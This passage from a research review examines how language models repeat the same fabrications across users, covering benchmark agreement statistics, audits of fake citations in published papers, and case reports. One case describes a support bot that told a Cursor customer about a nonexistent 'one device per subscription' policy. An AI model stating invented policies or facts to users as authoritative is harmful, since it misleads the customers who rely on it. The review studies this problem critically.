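The detector may also have rejected correct code. It flagged the name "pil" 36 times, more than any other, but correct Python programs use PIL to load the image library Pillow. Both models could therefore have been counted as failing for writing the same correct line. The paper doesn't report how many of the 71 repeated failures involved the same false name. It recommends a backup model from a different family but doesn't test one.

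*Refusing the Impossible* tested 17 models on 270 impossible programming requests, which either named something nonexistent or asked for something that can't be done. The choice of request explained 34% of the variation in whether a model fabricated, while the choice of model explained only 15%. Eleven requests led all 17 models to fabricate, and 33 led at least 16 to do so.

Most of these prompts introduced the false entity, so the benchmark mainly measures whether models accept the same false premise. Larger models may not do much better on some false premises. The five largest models still treated nonexistent npm and Rust packages as real in 85% of responses, compared with 100% for the four smallest. The difference was greater for theoretical impossibilities, such as an algorithm that would violate a known mathematical limit, where fabrication fell from 84% among the smallest models to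 32% among the largest.

If each of the 17 models had failed independently at its own average rate, we would expect all of them to fail on about 0.002 of the 270 requests, but they all failed on 11. This calculation assumes the requests were equally difficult, though, when some contained an obvious spelling mistake and others a plausible package name.

### What counts as independent

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) make the same objection in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* to earlier comparisons of models, including the one by Kim and colleagues, which Garg co-wrote. Monoculture means that many people rely on the same system or on systems with shared components. Jo and colleagues argue that any measurement of excess agreement depends on what researchers assume independent models would look like and on which models and questions they choose to compare.

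Two unrelated models, like two sessions of one model, can seem to make correlated errors simply because some questions are harder than others. For example, if two models answer 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones, their errors can be correlated across all 100 questions even if they are independent on any given question.

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
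| Chance that each model is wrong | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| Chance that both are wrong | 1% | 25% | 13% |

Based only on each model's 30% error rate, we would expect both to be wrong on 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of the questions. The actual figure is 13% entirely because the set mixes easy and hard questions, so the difference is not evidence of a connection between the models.

Kim and colleagues' measure avoids this problem because it includes only questions that both models got wrong, but it still assumes that all the wrong options are equally attractive. If one wrong option attracts 75% of errors and the other two attract 12.5% each, two independent models that are both wrong will agree about 59% of the time (0.75² + 2 × 0.125²), which is almost exactly the average on HELM.

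To allow for such differences, Jo and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates the chance that a model answers a question correctly as

Φ(*aθ* + *d*)

where *θ* is the model's ability, *d* is how easy the question is, *a* is how much the result depends on ability, and Φ converts the total into a probability. They applied the formula to each answer option separately, so it could also allow for tempting wrong answers. When they reanalysed the HELM and Hugging Face data in this way, much of the excess correlation disappeared. For some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

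The method estimates difficulty from the models' own answers, so this doesn't prove that the models are independent. If every model had learned the same falsehood, the question would just appear hard. Jo and colleagues showed this effect by analysing OpenAI's models alone, which seemed almost uncorrelated although they probably share training data and methods. The correlation among the OpenAI models became visible when the researchers added other companies' models, which disagreed with OpenAI's on some questions.

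Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain any pattern of agreement. At the extreme, it could assign each question a hidden property that determines exactly which models get it right, leaving no agreement unexplained. Researchers therefore have to decide in advance what the baseline may explain, and Jo and colleagues recommend checking whether a result holds under several reasonable choices.

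### Results that survive the objection

The raw agreement rates don't depend on a baseline. A user who gets the same wrong answer from two models is equally misled whether the models learned it from the same text or the question has one especially plausible wrong answer. The choice of baseline matters for explaining the agreement and for predicting whether more varied training would reduce it.

The evidence that related models share more errors is also fairly robust. Question difficulty can't easily explain why pairs from the same company agree more than other pairs that answered the same questions. In the Hugging Face data, Jo and colleagues found two groups of models, which matched the models' origins better than their overall accuracy or their strengths in particular subjects. They conclude that these models have some excess agreement. For HELM, they could not tell whether the models were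 independent or too similar for the method to detect their shared errors.

Models can prefer certain answer letters regardless of the options' content, which could also produce spurious agreement. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), for example, the GPT-4.1 models chose D less often than the other letters. To test for this effect, Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions, using a baseline that preserved how often each model chose each wrong letter.

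| Model compared with GPT-4.1 | Questions both got wrong | Same wrong option | Expected from letter habits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

The models agreed more than would be expected from how often each chose each answer letter, although the result for Opus was not statistically significant. The baseline did not account for some wrong answers being more tempting than others. Ding also notes that a few questions may have had the wrong answer marked as correct, in which case two models that both answered correctly would be counted as sharing an error.

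Letter preferences can also distort larger comparisons. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for patterns in the errors of 24 models and found that the largest, apart from overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters. The preference depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, and only a smaller excess remained without it.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, did adjust for some wrong answers being more tempting than others. They ran 38 models on ten benchmarks, five times each. For each pair of models, they used the other models' errors to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question would match by chance. Most pairs still shared more wrong answers than expected. Question difficulty could explain part of this excess, because they assumed that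 whether one model got a question wrong was unrelated to whether the other did.

Difficulty is a less likely explanation for the differences between pairs. Tieman and Markou measured how many patterns each pair of models shared in their ordinary writing by compressing samples of it, since texts with shared patterns take up less space when compressed together. After adjusting for how often each character appeared, they sorted the pairs by similarity. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, excess agreement on wrong answers averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. It was about 0.14 whether or not a pair's responses were close in meaning. A user who wants a second opinion might therefore do better with a model that writes differently than with one that merely comes from another company, although the researchers did not test whether this improves the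 answers.

The finding that more accurate models share more errors is harder to interpret, because it could reflect which questions they miss. Suppose a test contains 30 ordinary questions, on which errors spread evenly over three wrong options, and 10 trick questions, on which every model that errs picks the same option. Two weak models that miss all 40 will give the same wrong answer on about 20, or 50%. Two stronger models that miss only the trick questions will agree on all of their errors, even if they are no more closely related than the weak ones. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't account for such differences between questions. Goel and colleagues found models only slightly more similar on harder questions, which is some evidence against this explanation, but their baseline also assumes that errors spread evenly over the wrong options.

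## Audits of published papers for repeated fake references

Naser and others measured which references models give when one researcher repeats the same request. Published papers contain references that many separate authors obtained using whatever models, prompts and search tools they had, and then kept. The papers leave out references that authors checked and deleted, and few authors explain how they compiled a bibliography. Papers are therefore better evidence of which fabrications people fail to catch than of how often models produce them.

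### Two audits of 2.5 million papers

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. They searched for each title in two large databases, then searched Google Scholar for the 1.54% that had no match. Because such searches miss some real works, the researchers treated the share of unmatched references before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 as ordinary error and attributed the later excess to language models.

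By August 2025, the excess had reached 1.91% of references on SSRN and between 0.21% and 0.39% in the other three collections. The researchers estimate 146,932 invented references for all of 2025, including a projection for the last months of the year, and consider this figure conservative. As a check, eight students searched by hand for 100 unmatched references from each collection. The share they judged to be invented was consistent with the estimates.

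The share of arXiv papers in which up to a tenth of the references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. The increase apparently came from many authors who each accepted a few fake references, rather than from a few careless authors, and most of the many presumably worked independently.

The other audit, Maxim Topaz and colleagues' Lancet letter *Fabricated citations* (2026), covers biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026. One in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a nonexistent article, up from one in 458 in 2025 and one in 2,828 in 2023, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). ThePrint reports a total of 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. Topaz told the outlet that 98.4% of the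 flagged papers had not been corrected, so other authors can still copy the fake references from them.

This total is surprisingly low, since Zhao and colleagues estimate that PubMed Central gained about 8,140 invented references in August 2025 alone. It is probably low partly because Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a PubMed identifier, a number that points to one article in the PubMed index. A nonexistent article has no such number, so the audit could catch an invented reference only if it carried a false number or another article's number. Practical Neurology notes that the audit also could not determine what caused the fabrications. Possible causes include uncritical use of AI, deliberate misconduct and paper mills, which are businesses that sell ready-made papers.

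Audits also differ in how they define a fake reference. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) found that about one in twenty papers at the 2025 NeurIPS and USENIX Security conferences had at least two likely phantom references. Russinovich and colleagues counted a reference as a phantom if its author list was substantially wrong, even if the title was real, whereas Zhao and colleagues compared only titles.

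### Counting repeated titles

None of these figures is a count of distinct fake titles. Ten papers citing the same fake reference add as much to the Lancet total as ten papers each citing a different one.

Zhao and colleagues' method also excludes the fake references that recur most. They accepted an unmatched title as real if Google Scholar had an entry for it with at least three citations, or if the title appeared in at least three records. This rule kept them from counting many obscure but real works as fake, but a fake title that a dozen authors have cited would also pass.

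The researchers also lowered the threshold from three citations to two, and the rise after 2022 remained. If a large share of the phantoms had exactly two citations, this should have flattened the rise considerably. Many phantoms therefore probably appear in only one paper, which fits Naser's finding that invented references mostly change from one run to the next.

Some repetition should still occur at this scale. Suppose 20 authors write about the same narrow topic, each uses five invented references, and each reference has a 1% chance of also reaching any other given author. We would then expect about ten matching pairs (100 references × 19 other authors × 1% = 19, halved because this counts each pair twice). The 1% is the low end of the estimate from Naser's data on identical prompts. Real authors word their requests differently and delete some of what they get, so the true number of pairs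 would be smaller.

### Real references that look invented

An auditor counting repeated fake references first has to remove real references that software has misread. In *The 17% Gap*, İlter (2026) checked 5,514 citations in 50 survey papers about language models and generative AI. The software failed to trace 939 of them (17%), all of which İlter calls phantoms. But the paper attributes 78.5% of the 939 to errors in extracting text from PDFs and 16.4% to DOIs (permanent identifiers for documents) that led nowhere. It classifies only the remaining 48 (5.1%) as pure inventions, which is 0.9% of all the citations checked.

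The 5.1% is not very reliable either, because İlter's software sorted the citations by a single similarity score. It classed a citation as an invention if the closest real title was less than 25% similar, and as an extraction error if the similarity was between 25% and 50%. An invented title made of familiar academic words could easily score above 25%, while a real report that no database lists could score below it.

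Checking references by hand gives more reliable results but takes much longer. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education research, started with 464 suspicious references and confirmed that 30, in 14 papers, were fabricated. Seven of the 30 were in a single conference paper.

Extraction errors distort counts of recurrence even more than the overall rate, because software tends to repeat the same error. In İlter's audit, 29 of the dead DOIs were the same fragment, "10.48550/ar", probably because the software had cut off the rest. If a program garbles the title of a popular article, it can wrongly report the same fake reference for every paper that cites the article. Churilov had the same problem with correct module names that looked like invented packages.

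One paper can also appear twice, as a preprint and as a published article. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints containing unmatched references through to publication and estimate that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions. A search would find each of those references in two documents, although only one team had used it. Counting teams instead of documents would avoid this double counting.

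### Recurring authors

Fake references with different titles can still credit the same people. Zhao and colleagues found that authors named in fake references were 22.2% less likely to match an existing researcher than authors named in real ones. The researchers who did match had published 68.8% more papers and received 58.3% more citations than those named in comparable real references.

Xu and colleagues suggest this happens because models combine the authors, venues and technical terms most strongly associated with a field. For example, a false reference about AI might pair the surname Vaswani with the NeurIPS conference. Similarly, *Testing Our Foundations* describes a phantom reference whose supposed authors were all prominent in computing education but had published nothing together that year.

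This tilt towards prominent scholars is a correlation in one part of a reference, and we can't convert it into a collision probability without knowing how often each scholar appears. The real references in papers with phantom ones also favoured prominent authors, perhaps because a model had suggested many of those too.

Invented authors can recur together. *The Ghost Couple* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) found the names Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen in hundreds of AI-generated documents, as volcano experts, astronauts, podcast hosts and academic co-authors. Models produced such pairs far more often than chance would predict. Suppose each name appears in 2% of a model's documents. If the model chose the names independently, both would appear in 0.04% of documents, but if Marcus Chen appears in half of the documents that name Elena Vasquez, both appear in 1%. Extra co-authors therefore add less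 variety to fake references than they would if the model chose each name independently.

### "Education governance and datafication"

Researchers have traced one recurring fake reference in unusual detail. In December 2025 Ben Williamson, an education researcher at the University of Edinburgh and a journal editor, found that a submission cited an article under his name that he had never written. In *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, Williamson (2026) recalls searching for the title online and finding another version of the reference, which named Nelli Piattoeva as co-author.

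| | In the submission | Online |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Title | Education governance and datafication | Education governance and datafication |
| Authors | Williamson | Williamson and Piattoeva |
| Year | 2021 | 2022 |
| Journal | *European Educational Research Journal* | *Education and Information Technologies* |
| Volume and pages | 20(3), 279–296 | 27, 3515–3531 |

Neither article exists, but much of the information is plausible. Williamson studies all the topics in the title, has published in the first journal and has written with Piattoeva, though not in the second journal.

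The librarian Aaron Tay reports in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that the same phantom reference had 43 citations in Google Scholar. A follow-up study, *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* (2026), analysed 137 papers found through Google Scholar and Google. It concludes that the false references recombined real authors, journals, dates and keywords, and reports duplication in nearly 30% of cases. If each case is one citing paper, about 40 of the 137 had a reference that matched another.

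The 30% figure measures how closely the versions of one widespread phantom reference match. It is not an estimate of how many phantom references recur, because the study began with one already known to recur.

The title stayed the same while everything else in the reference except Williamson's name changed, although we would normally expect a title to vary more than a journal or year. It may have recurred because it is so generic. "Education governance and datafication" joins two research topics with "and", and a model asked for Williamson's work on those topics has few titles to choose from that are more obvious. Similarly, a naming convention leaves few obvious choices for the name of an invented package.

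The follow-up study also looked at ten AI-generated essays on datafication and school governance. Of their references, 9.2% were invented, and one exactly matched the most common version of the phantom. A new session can therefore give the same phantom to another user, though the phantom was already online by then, so the model could have found it in a search or learned it in training instead of inventing it again.

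The study asked ChatGPT 5-mini how it produces citations, and the reply was that it rebuilds plausible references from learned patterns. This is weak evidence about the cause, since a model's explanation of how it works can also be fabricated.

### Phantoms older than language models

Tay argues that people were creating and spreading phantom references long before chatbots. They mistype titles, misremember articles, merge two papers into one and copy references without reading the originals. Some of the papers that cited the Williamson phantom are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Williamson and Piattoeva had published real work on related topics in 2019 and 2020, and someone could have confused these publications without using a model.

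Tay also warns that these citing papers came from very poor sources and may be misdated. If the 2019 paper cited a version dated 2021 or 2022, like the two that Williamson found, its date is almost certainly false. The early dates make a human origin possible but don't prove it.

The management scholar Anne-Wil Harzing investigated a nonexistent article by "Van der Geer" that had about 400 citations. *The mystery of the phantom reference* (2017) traces it to Elsevier's instructions for journal authors, which used it as an example of how to format a reference, and reports that about 90% of the citations came from Procedia, a series of conference proceedings.

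Harzing's follow-up, *The phantom reference strikes again* (2019), examined 11 later journal articles that cited the phantom. Three listed it in the bibliography but never mentioned it in the text, as we would expect if authors had left the example in by accident. Hundreds of people had used the same phantom because they worked from the same instructions.

Google Scholar can also spread phantom references. When it can't match a reference to a document, it may create an entry marked "citation", which has no linked article but still collects a citation count. These entries are useful for real works that aren't online, but someone who sees 43 citations may assume that the article exists and cite it too, which raises the count further. Tay believes that Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex avoid this by not creating entries for unmatched references.

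Zhao and colleagues found a steep rise since 2024 in references that matched no real publication but already appeared in Google Scholar as citations. A single paper may be enough to create a Google Scholar entry, so the rise doesn't show how many of these fake references other authors have repeated.

Search tools can also present a fake reference as real. Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find Williamson's supposed article, and it said the article existed and pointed to a journal's web page that only cited it. The paid version sometimes recognised the fake by finding a social media post that exposed it, but its conclusion varied with the prompt.

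### Separate sessions, copying or search

When two papers contain the same fake reference, the same model may have invented it for each author in separate sessions, one author may have copied it from the other paper, or a search tool may have found the first paper and passed its reference on to the second author. Only the first case is a correlated fabrication, because in the other two the reference came from the first paper. Deleting a false entry from a database can stop people from copying it, but a model could still invent the same reference for another user.

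Misprints in citations pose a similar problem. Simkin and Roychowdhury (2003), whose work Tay cites, used misprints repeated across bibliographies to estimate that only about 20% of people who cite a paper have read it. Two people who type a reference separately are unlikely to make the same mistake, so a repeated misprint suggests copying. Suppose citations to a famous article contain 100 misprints, only 20 of them distinct. If no two people made the same mistake independently, 20 authors introduced the errors and 80 copied them.

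That assumption is less safe for language models. Applied to the Williamson phantom, the misprint method would count every exact duplicate as a copy, although some may have come from separate sessions. It would also count every variant as a new invention, although an author might have copied the title and changed the rest.

Several kinds of evidence can help to separate the three explanations:

| Evidence | Separate sessions | Copying by an author | Search tool |
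| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dates | The second author may have finished before the first paper was public | The second author had access to the first paper | The first paper or its references were already online |
| Journal, year and pages | Often differ | Usually match, including odd details | Usually match, unless the model fills in gaps |
| Links between the papers | Not necessary | The second paper may cite the first or share a run of other references | The saved conversation may contain a link to the first paper |
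| New sessions without search | The phantom sometimes returns | No particular reason for it to return | It disappears unless the model can also invent it or has learned it |

Dates can sometimes rule out copying. If two teams submitted their papers before either became public, neither could have found the fake reference in the other's work, though both might have copied it from a third paper. The date printed on a paper isn't enough for this test, because that date can be false. Brzozowski and Chung found 1,655 records with real DOIs but invented authors and nonexistent journals. Timestamps from DataCite, which registers DOIs, showed that the records had also been backdated.

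Matching details are harder to interpret because their value depends on how much the model varies. Suppose an auditor initially considers copying twice as likely as separate sessions. Assume that authors who copy a reference keep its page numbers 80% of the time, and that two sessions which invent the same title agree on the pages 5% of the time. If the pages match, the odds in favour of copying become

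2 × 0.80/0.05 = 32 to 1

If the pages differ, the odds of copying are 2 × 0.20/0.95, or about 0.4 to 1, so separate sessions become the more likely explanation. But if two separate sessions would agree on the pages half the time, a match gives odds of only 3.2 to 1 for copying. An auditor therefore needs to test the model with repeated queries to know how strongly a match supports copying.

The two versions that Williamson found differ in their authors, year, journal, volume and pages. Someone copying one from the other would have had little reason to change all of these, so direct copying is unlikely. Two sessions with a model could easily have produced the difference, or a search tool could have supplied the title and a model could have filled in the rest. The 43 citations in Google Scholar probably have a mixture of origins, and Tay lists all three explanations as possible contributors.

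Links between papers can suggest that a fake reference was copied, but a lack of links can't easily rule out copying, because an author may take a reference from a paper's bibliography without citing that paper. A shared run of references in the same order would be stronger evidence, as would a common template like the one that spread the Van der Geer article. But a model might also list well-known papers in the same order for several users, so the strongest evidence comes from shared references that are obscure or contain mistakes.

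The most direct test is to check whether the model reproduces the phantom in new sessions with search switched off. Ideally, its training data would predate the phantom's first appearance, so that it could not have learned the reference from a published paper. The experimenter should also vary the prompts, because different authors would have asked in different ways. If a phantom has a 1% chance of appearing in each session, ten sessions have only about a 10% chance of producing it at least once, and about 300 sessions are needed for a 95% chance. The exact match among the ten essays suggests that the Williamson phantom had a higher than 1% chance of appearing for its topic, whether because the model tended to invent it or because it copied it from an existing text.

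Comparing that older model with a newer one could show whether publication has made models more likely to produce the phantom. Tay proposes a related test of whether phantoms from before the chatbot era appear unusually often in models' answers. He doubts that they do, because each one makes up a tiny fraction of the training data. A phantom with dozens of citations could be an exception, since memorisation rose steeply with repetition in the small models that Kandpal and colleagues tested. Differences between its versions would weaken the effect.

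## Case reports of one invention reaching many people

An auditor who finds a fake reference in a paper usually has to guess what the model told the author. But people occasionally save a chatbot's answer or act on it publicly. If the same falsehood appears in several of these cases, we can ask whether the model gave it to each person separately.

### The Cursor login policy

In April 2025, customers of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, found that logging in on one machine logged them out on another. One of them, who posted on Reddit as BrokenToasterOven, emailed support and got an answer from "Sam", not knowing that Sam was a bot. *Company apologizes after AI support agent invents policy that causes user uproar* (2025) quotes Sam's reply that Cursor worked with "one device per subscription as a core security feature".

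Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor's developer, Anysphere, then wrote on Reddit that no such policy existed and that customers could use several machines. The logouts apparently came from a bug that created unwanted sessions on slow connections, according to a Register report reproduced in Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*. Truell said the company had refunded the customer and started labelling support emails written by AI.

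Nobody has published how many customers received the false policy. The Register wrote that "some folks" got it, and freeCodeCamp (2026) refers to "multiple users", but the press coverage quotes only one email. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, says the original post was about customers in general, so the later mentions of several users may all come from one person's account. The company did not respond to Goldman's request for comment.

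Far more people believed the policy than could have heard it from the bot. Readers of the Reddit post took it as official confirmation, and some reportedly cancelled their subscriptions. These readers don't count as recipients of a correlated fabrication, because they all got the falsehood from one published email. The case would involve a correlated fabrication only if the bot sent the policy to at least two customers who wrote in separately.

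The bot may not have invented the policy from nothing. On Cursor's own forum, people gave customers similar but milder rules:

- In *2nd Computer on PRO license?*, a customer learned that there was a limit on how many devices could be logged in at once, and that it probably wasn't written down anywhere.
- When v-machine, in *macOs with virtualized Fedora*, asked about the policy, one person replied that an account should be used on one machine at a time. Another said that two or three devices were fine but that using them simultaneously might be flagged as misuse.
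- A reply in *Can a Cursor subscription be used on two devices simultaneously* warned that "our system" might treat simultaneous use as abuse and log one device out.

If the bot could read these replies, or support documents with similar advice, it may have turned "one machine at a time" into "one device per subscription". Its answer would then be partly a misreading of a real text that would have been available in every session. freeCodeCamp describes another company that released a feature but forgot to update its support bot's database, and the bot told a paying customer that the feature didn't exist. The same information would have been missing for anyone else who asked about the feature.

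The forum also shows how customers could come to believe in a rule without the bot's help. In the thread *Auto logout frequently when use in [Maybe] multiple devices*, people complained about a fault until someone told them not to use several devices at once. Later posts call the logouts a rule, a policy and a restriction that the company should have disclosed before taking payment.

A support template could also explain the repetition. Melanie Warrick, another Cursor customer, told Goldman that she had received the same "canned, likely AI-generated response" several times about a different problem. That response could have been stored text, or a model could have generated nearly the same answer each time. If the company stored the false policy once and reused it, everyone received the same single invention, as with a cached answer.

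Even without a template, the conditions favoured repetition. A single bug led many customers to ask the same question at about the same time, and the same bot answered them, presumably with the same hidden instructions. Few real situations are closer to experiments in which researchers send one prompt repeatedly. freeCodeCamp illustrates how to catch fabrications by asking a question several times and looking for conflicting answers. In its hypothetical example, this bot is asked five times whether two-device login is blocked and gives five conflicting answers. But if the bot really gave many customers the same rule, its answers would have agreed and the check would have missed the error.

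### Elias Thorne as an author

Elias, the name that appeared in about a quarter of Hamilton and Mimno's 20,000 stories, has also appeared with the surname Thorne and a list of publications. In *Meet Elias Thorne, top 50 oncology author*, May describes asking Gemini twice for "a story in 10 sentences". Both stories began "The old lighthouse keeper, Elias, polished the brass railing", and the other nine sentences also matched. May then gave the same prompt to eight models, including DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.3, at their default temperatures. Four wrote about a lighthouse keeper, and two of those named him Elias.

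A preference for one name wouldn't be enough to make two ten-sentence stories match. If each sentence had an 80% chance of matching once all the earlier ones had matched, the two stories would be identical only about 11% of the time. May attributes the match to instruction tuning, which he thinks makes a model favour a few safe stories when the prompt contains no detail. Two runs aren't enough to rule out luck or a stored answer.

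On Amazon, May found Elias Thorne listed as the author of a handbook of alternative cancer treatments, a guide to YouTube's algorithm, a book on Greek mythology and a psychological thriller. The cancer handbook had 55 reviews, averaging 4.4 stars, and ranked 18th in oncology nursing and 32nd in leukaemia. But these categories are small, and the book ranked about 2.7 millionth among all books, so it probably had few buyers.

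A reader of the cancer handbook may take Elias for a real person who knows about cancer, whereas in a story he is only a character. May argues that no human would write on all four subjects. That makes it likely that a model wrote at least some of the books, but not that a model chose the byline each time. Four people could have separately accepted the name from a chatbot, which would make it a correlated fabrication. Or one publisher could have used the same pen name four times, or borrowed it from someone else's book. Amazon could presumably settle this by checking which accounts uploaded the books.

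Other evidence makes a single publisher less likely. 404 Media reports that stories about Elias have also spread to YouTube and fake news sites. May found that Google searches for "Elias Thorne" were flat from 2015 until late 2025 and peaked in early 2026, months before 404 Media's article in June. But Google Trends shows searches relative to their own peak, so a small number of curious readers could produce a spike for a name that hardly anyone used to look up.

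The buyers of the handbook are not independent recipients, because they all saw the same listing, just as Cursor's customers read the same Reddit post. Only the people who published under the name might have received it independently.

### Invented staff at the Electronic Frontier Foundation

In June 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights organisation, complained that a site called News-USA Today had quoted five nonexistent EFF experts in two months: Sarah Chen, Javier Morales, Caitlin Chin, Emma Rodriguez and Mikko Kopponen. EFF got no answer from the site's listed contacts, and on 9 June the site quoted a sixth invented person, "Executive Director Jared Cohen".

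All six names are different, although people often have this kind of story in mind when they talk about a model repeating itself. The model repeats the pattern of an EFF expert with a suitable quotation, but the name changes, much as the title does in most invented references. Six names are too few to show that no name was especially likely. If each came from a separate article, a name with a 30% chance of being chosen each time would still appear at most once about 42% of the time.

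The articles also appeared on one site, so one operator with one prompt may have produced them all. EFF doesn't claim to know how they were made, or whether the site used AI at all. Sarah Chen shares a surname with Marcus Chen, the invented expert whom Brzozowski and Chung found in hundreds of AI-generated documents, but the name is too common for this to mean much.

Several unrelated outlets have published similar falsehoods about the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), but there is no sign that any two published the same one. In September 2025 EFF reported that WebProNews had attributed a quotation to Eva Galperin, a real EFF employee, who confirmed that she had never spoken to the site. WebProNews didn't answer a request for comment and then misattributed a statement to another real employee, Corynne McSherry. The Arabian Post removed a third article after EFF contacted an editor.

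It would now be harder to show that a model had invented one of the six names again. Techdirt's *‘News’ Site Keeps Hallucinating EFF Staffers* republished EFF's complaint, so the names appear together on at least two well-known sites. A search tool could retrieve them without the context and present them as real.

### A feature that Soundslice did not have

The best evidence of separate recipients comes from Soundslice, a website that turns photographs of sheet music into notation that users can play back and edit. Its founder describes the case in *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists* (Holovaty, 2025). He regularly checked the error logs for images that the scanner had handled badly. Over a few months in 2025, he began to see screenshots of ChatGPT conversations containing ASCII tablature, a way of writing guitar music with ordinary keyboard characters that Soundslice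 had never supported.

Holovaty was puzzled for weeks until he tried ChatGPT himself and got instructions to enter the tablature on Soundslice to hear it played. New users had evidently been creating accounts because of the same instructions, and 404 Media's *ChatGPT Hallucinated a Feature, Forcing Human Developers to Add It* reports that they kept trying to use the missing feature.

These users had little opportunity to influence one another. They arrived over several months, and each screenshot came from a conversation with ChatGPT. Holovaty then got the same false claim in a session of his own. The users presumably wanted to hear different music, so ChatGPT must have made the claim in response to many different prompts. Some of them could instead have come to Soundslice because of a popular tutorial, but that wouldn't explain why ChatGPT gave Holovaty the same instruction, unless ChatGPT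 had learned it from the tutorial.

A model that knew what Soundslice did could also easily infer the feature without having read about it, because a site that plays written music might well accept tablature. Even if the wording of ChatGPT's advice varied from user to user, anyone who believed it would end up on the same website.

The number of users is also unknown in this case. Holovaty calls them "a steady stream". BusinessGhana's *ChatGPT hallucinated about music app Soundslice so often* reports that the screenshots were too few to strain the company's storage or bandwidth. One person may have uploaded several, and others may have received the advice without following it.

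Soundslice decided to build the feature instead of posting a disclaimer, although Holovaty had mixed feelings about developing software in response to misinformation. ChatGPT's claim is now true, so anyone who tested it today would count it as correct. The same is true of huggingface-cli after Lanyado's experiment.

### Invented court cases

freeCodeCamp cites Damien Charlotin's database of cases in which a judge wrote that the court had received fabricated or inaccurate AI-generated material. The database grew from around 700 cases in January 2026 to 1,633 in late June. In April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, which advises OpenAI, filed a brief with more than 40 false citations, including the names of cases that don't exist.

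These totals count court cases, so they don't show whether unrelated lawyers have cited the same nonexistent case. A single filing can contain dozens of different inventions. But 1,633 court cases make about 1.3 million pairs, so if only one pair in 100,000 shared an invented precedent, there would be about 13 matches. A researcher could extract every false case name from the judges' orders and look for duplicates. Filing dates would help rule out copying, since a lawyer can't have taken a fake case from a brief filed later.

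### How these cases came to light

People often notice a fabrication because it is repeated, so a collection of cases will overrepresent repeated ones. Suppose models invent 10,000 different falsehoods about companies' products, of which 100 reach 50 customers each and the other 9,900 reach one customer each. Each customer has a 1% chance of complaining in public, and journalists write about a falsehood only if at least two people complain. On average, journalists will report about nine of the 100 repeated falsehoods and none of the others. Every published case will then involve repetition, although only 1% of the falsehoods were repeated, and about 91 of the repeated falsehoods will go unreported.

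A fabrication that reaches only one user can also become news if it is funny or expensive enough, and a repeated one can stay hidden if the people who receive it never discuss it with each other. Moderators of Cursor's Reddit forum deleted BrokenToasterOven's message. If they had done so before anyone read it, the false policy might have misled a few customers without becoming publicly known.

| Case | Who noticed | Records that could give a count |
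| --- | --- | --- |
| Cursor's login policy | A customer, then other Reddit users | Anysphere's support emails |
| Elias Thorne | A software engineer who repeated a prompt | Amazon's publishing accounts |
| EFF's invented staff | The organisation they supposedly worked for | The site's drafts and prompts |
| Soundslice's tablature feature | The founder, from error logs | Soundslice's uploads and OpenAI's conversation records |

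EFF and Soundslice could each see a pattern because they received the results of many separate articles or conversations. Williamson was in a similar position when the journal he edits received a paper citing a nonexistent article attributed to him. A customer who got a false answer from Sam could see only that answer, and needed Reddit to find out whether it was true.

Calculating a fabrication's rate requires counting everyone who asked the relevant question, as well as those who received the fabrication. Anysphere could calculate the rate from its support emails by dividing the number of customers who received the false policy by the number who asked about logouts. Soundslice couldn't do this because its logs include only people who followed ChatGPT's advice. Only OpenAI could count the guitarists who asked ChatGPT how to play their tablature and got an answer that didn't mention Soundslice.

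## Models and evidence of systemic risk

Case reports seldom show how many people received the same falsehood, so researchers mostly study the combined harm through calculations and simulations. These show that two services with the same error rate can carry very different risks.

### The same average with a wider spread

Suppose *n* people each ask a language model a question, and each has a probability *p* of getting a false answer. On average, *np* of them will get one. The variance of that number, which measures how far it tends to stray from the average, is

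*n* · *p*(1 − *p*) · [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

Here *ρ* (rho) is the average correlation between two users' errors. It is 0 if knowing that one user received an error doesn't help predict whether another did, and 1 if all users are right or wrong together.

With 10,000 users and an error rate of 1%, an average of 100 users will receive false answers. If errors are independent, the standard deviation is about 10, so the number will nearly always be between 70 and 130. If the correlation between any two users' errors (*ρ*) is 0.05, the standard deviation is about 223. Such a small correlation has a large effect because 10,000 users form about 50 million pairs.

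Very different patterns can produce the same correlation:

| | False answers on a normal day | False answers on a bad day | Frequency of bad days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frequent, moderate failures | 0 | 600 | One day in 6 |
| Rare, total failures | 95 | 10,000 | One day in 2,000 |

Both patterns average about 100 false answers a day and have a *ρ* of about 0.05. A company that could handle 600 angry customers would cope with the first pattern but not the second, so the correlation alone doesn't show how bad the worst day could be.

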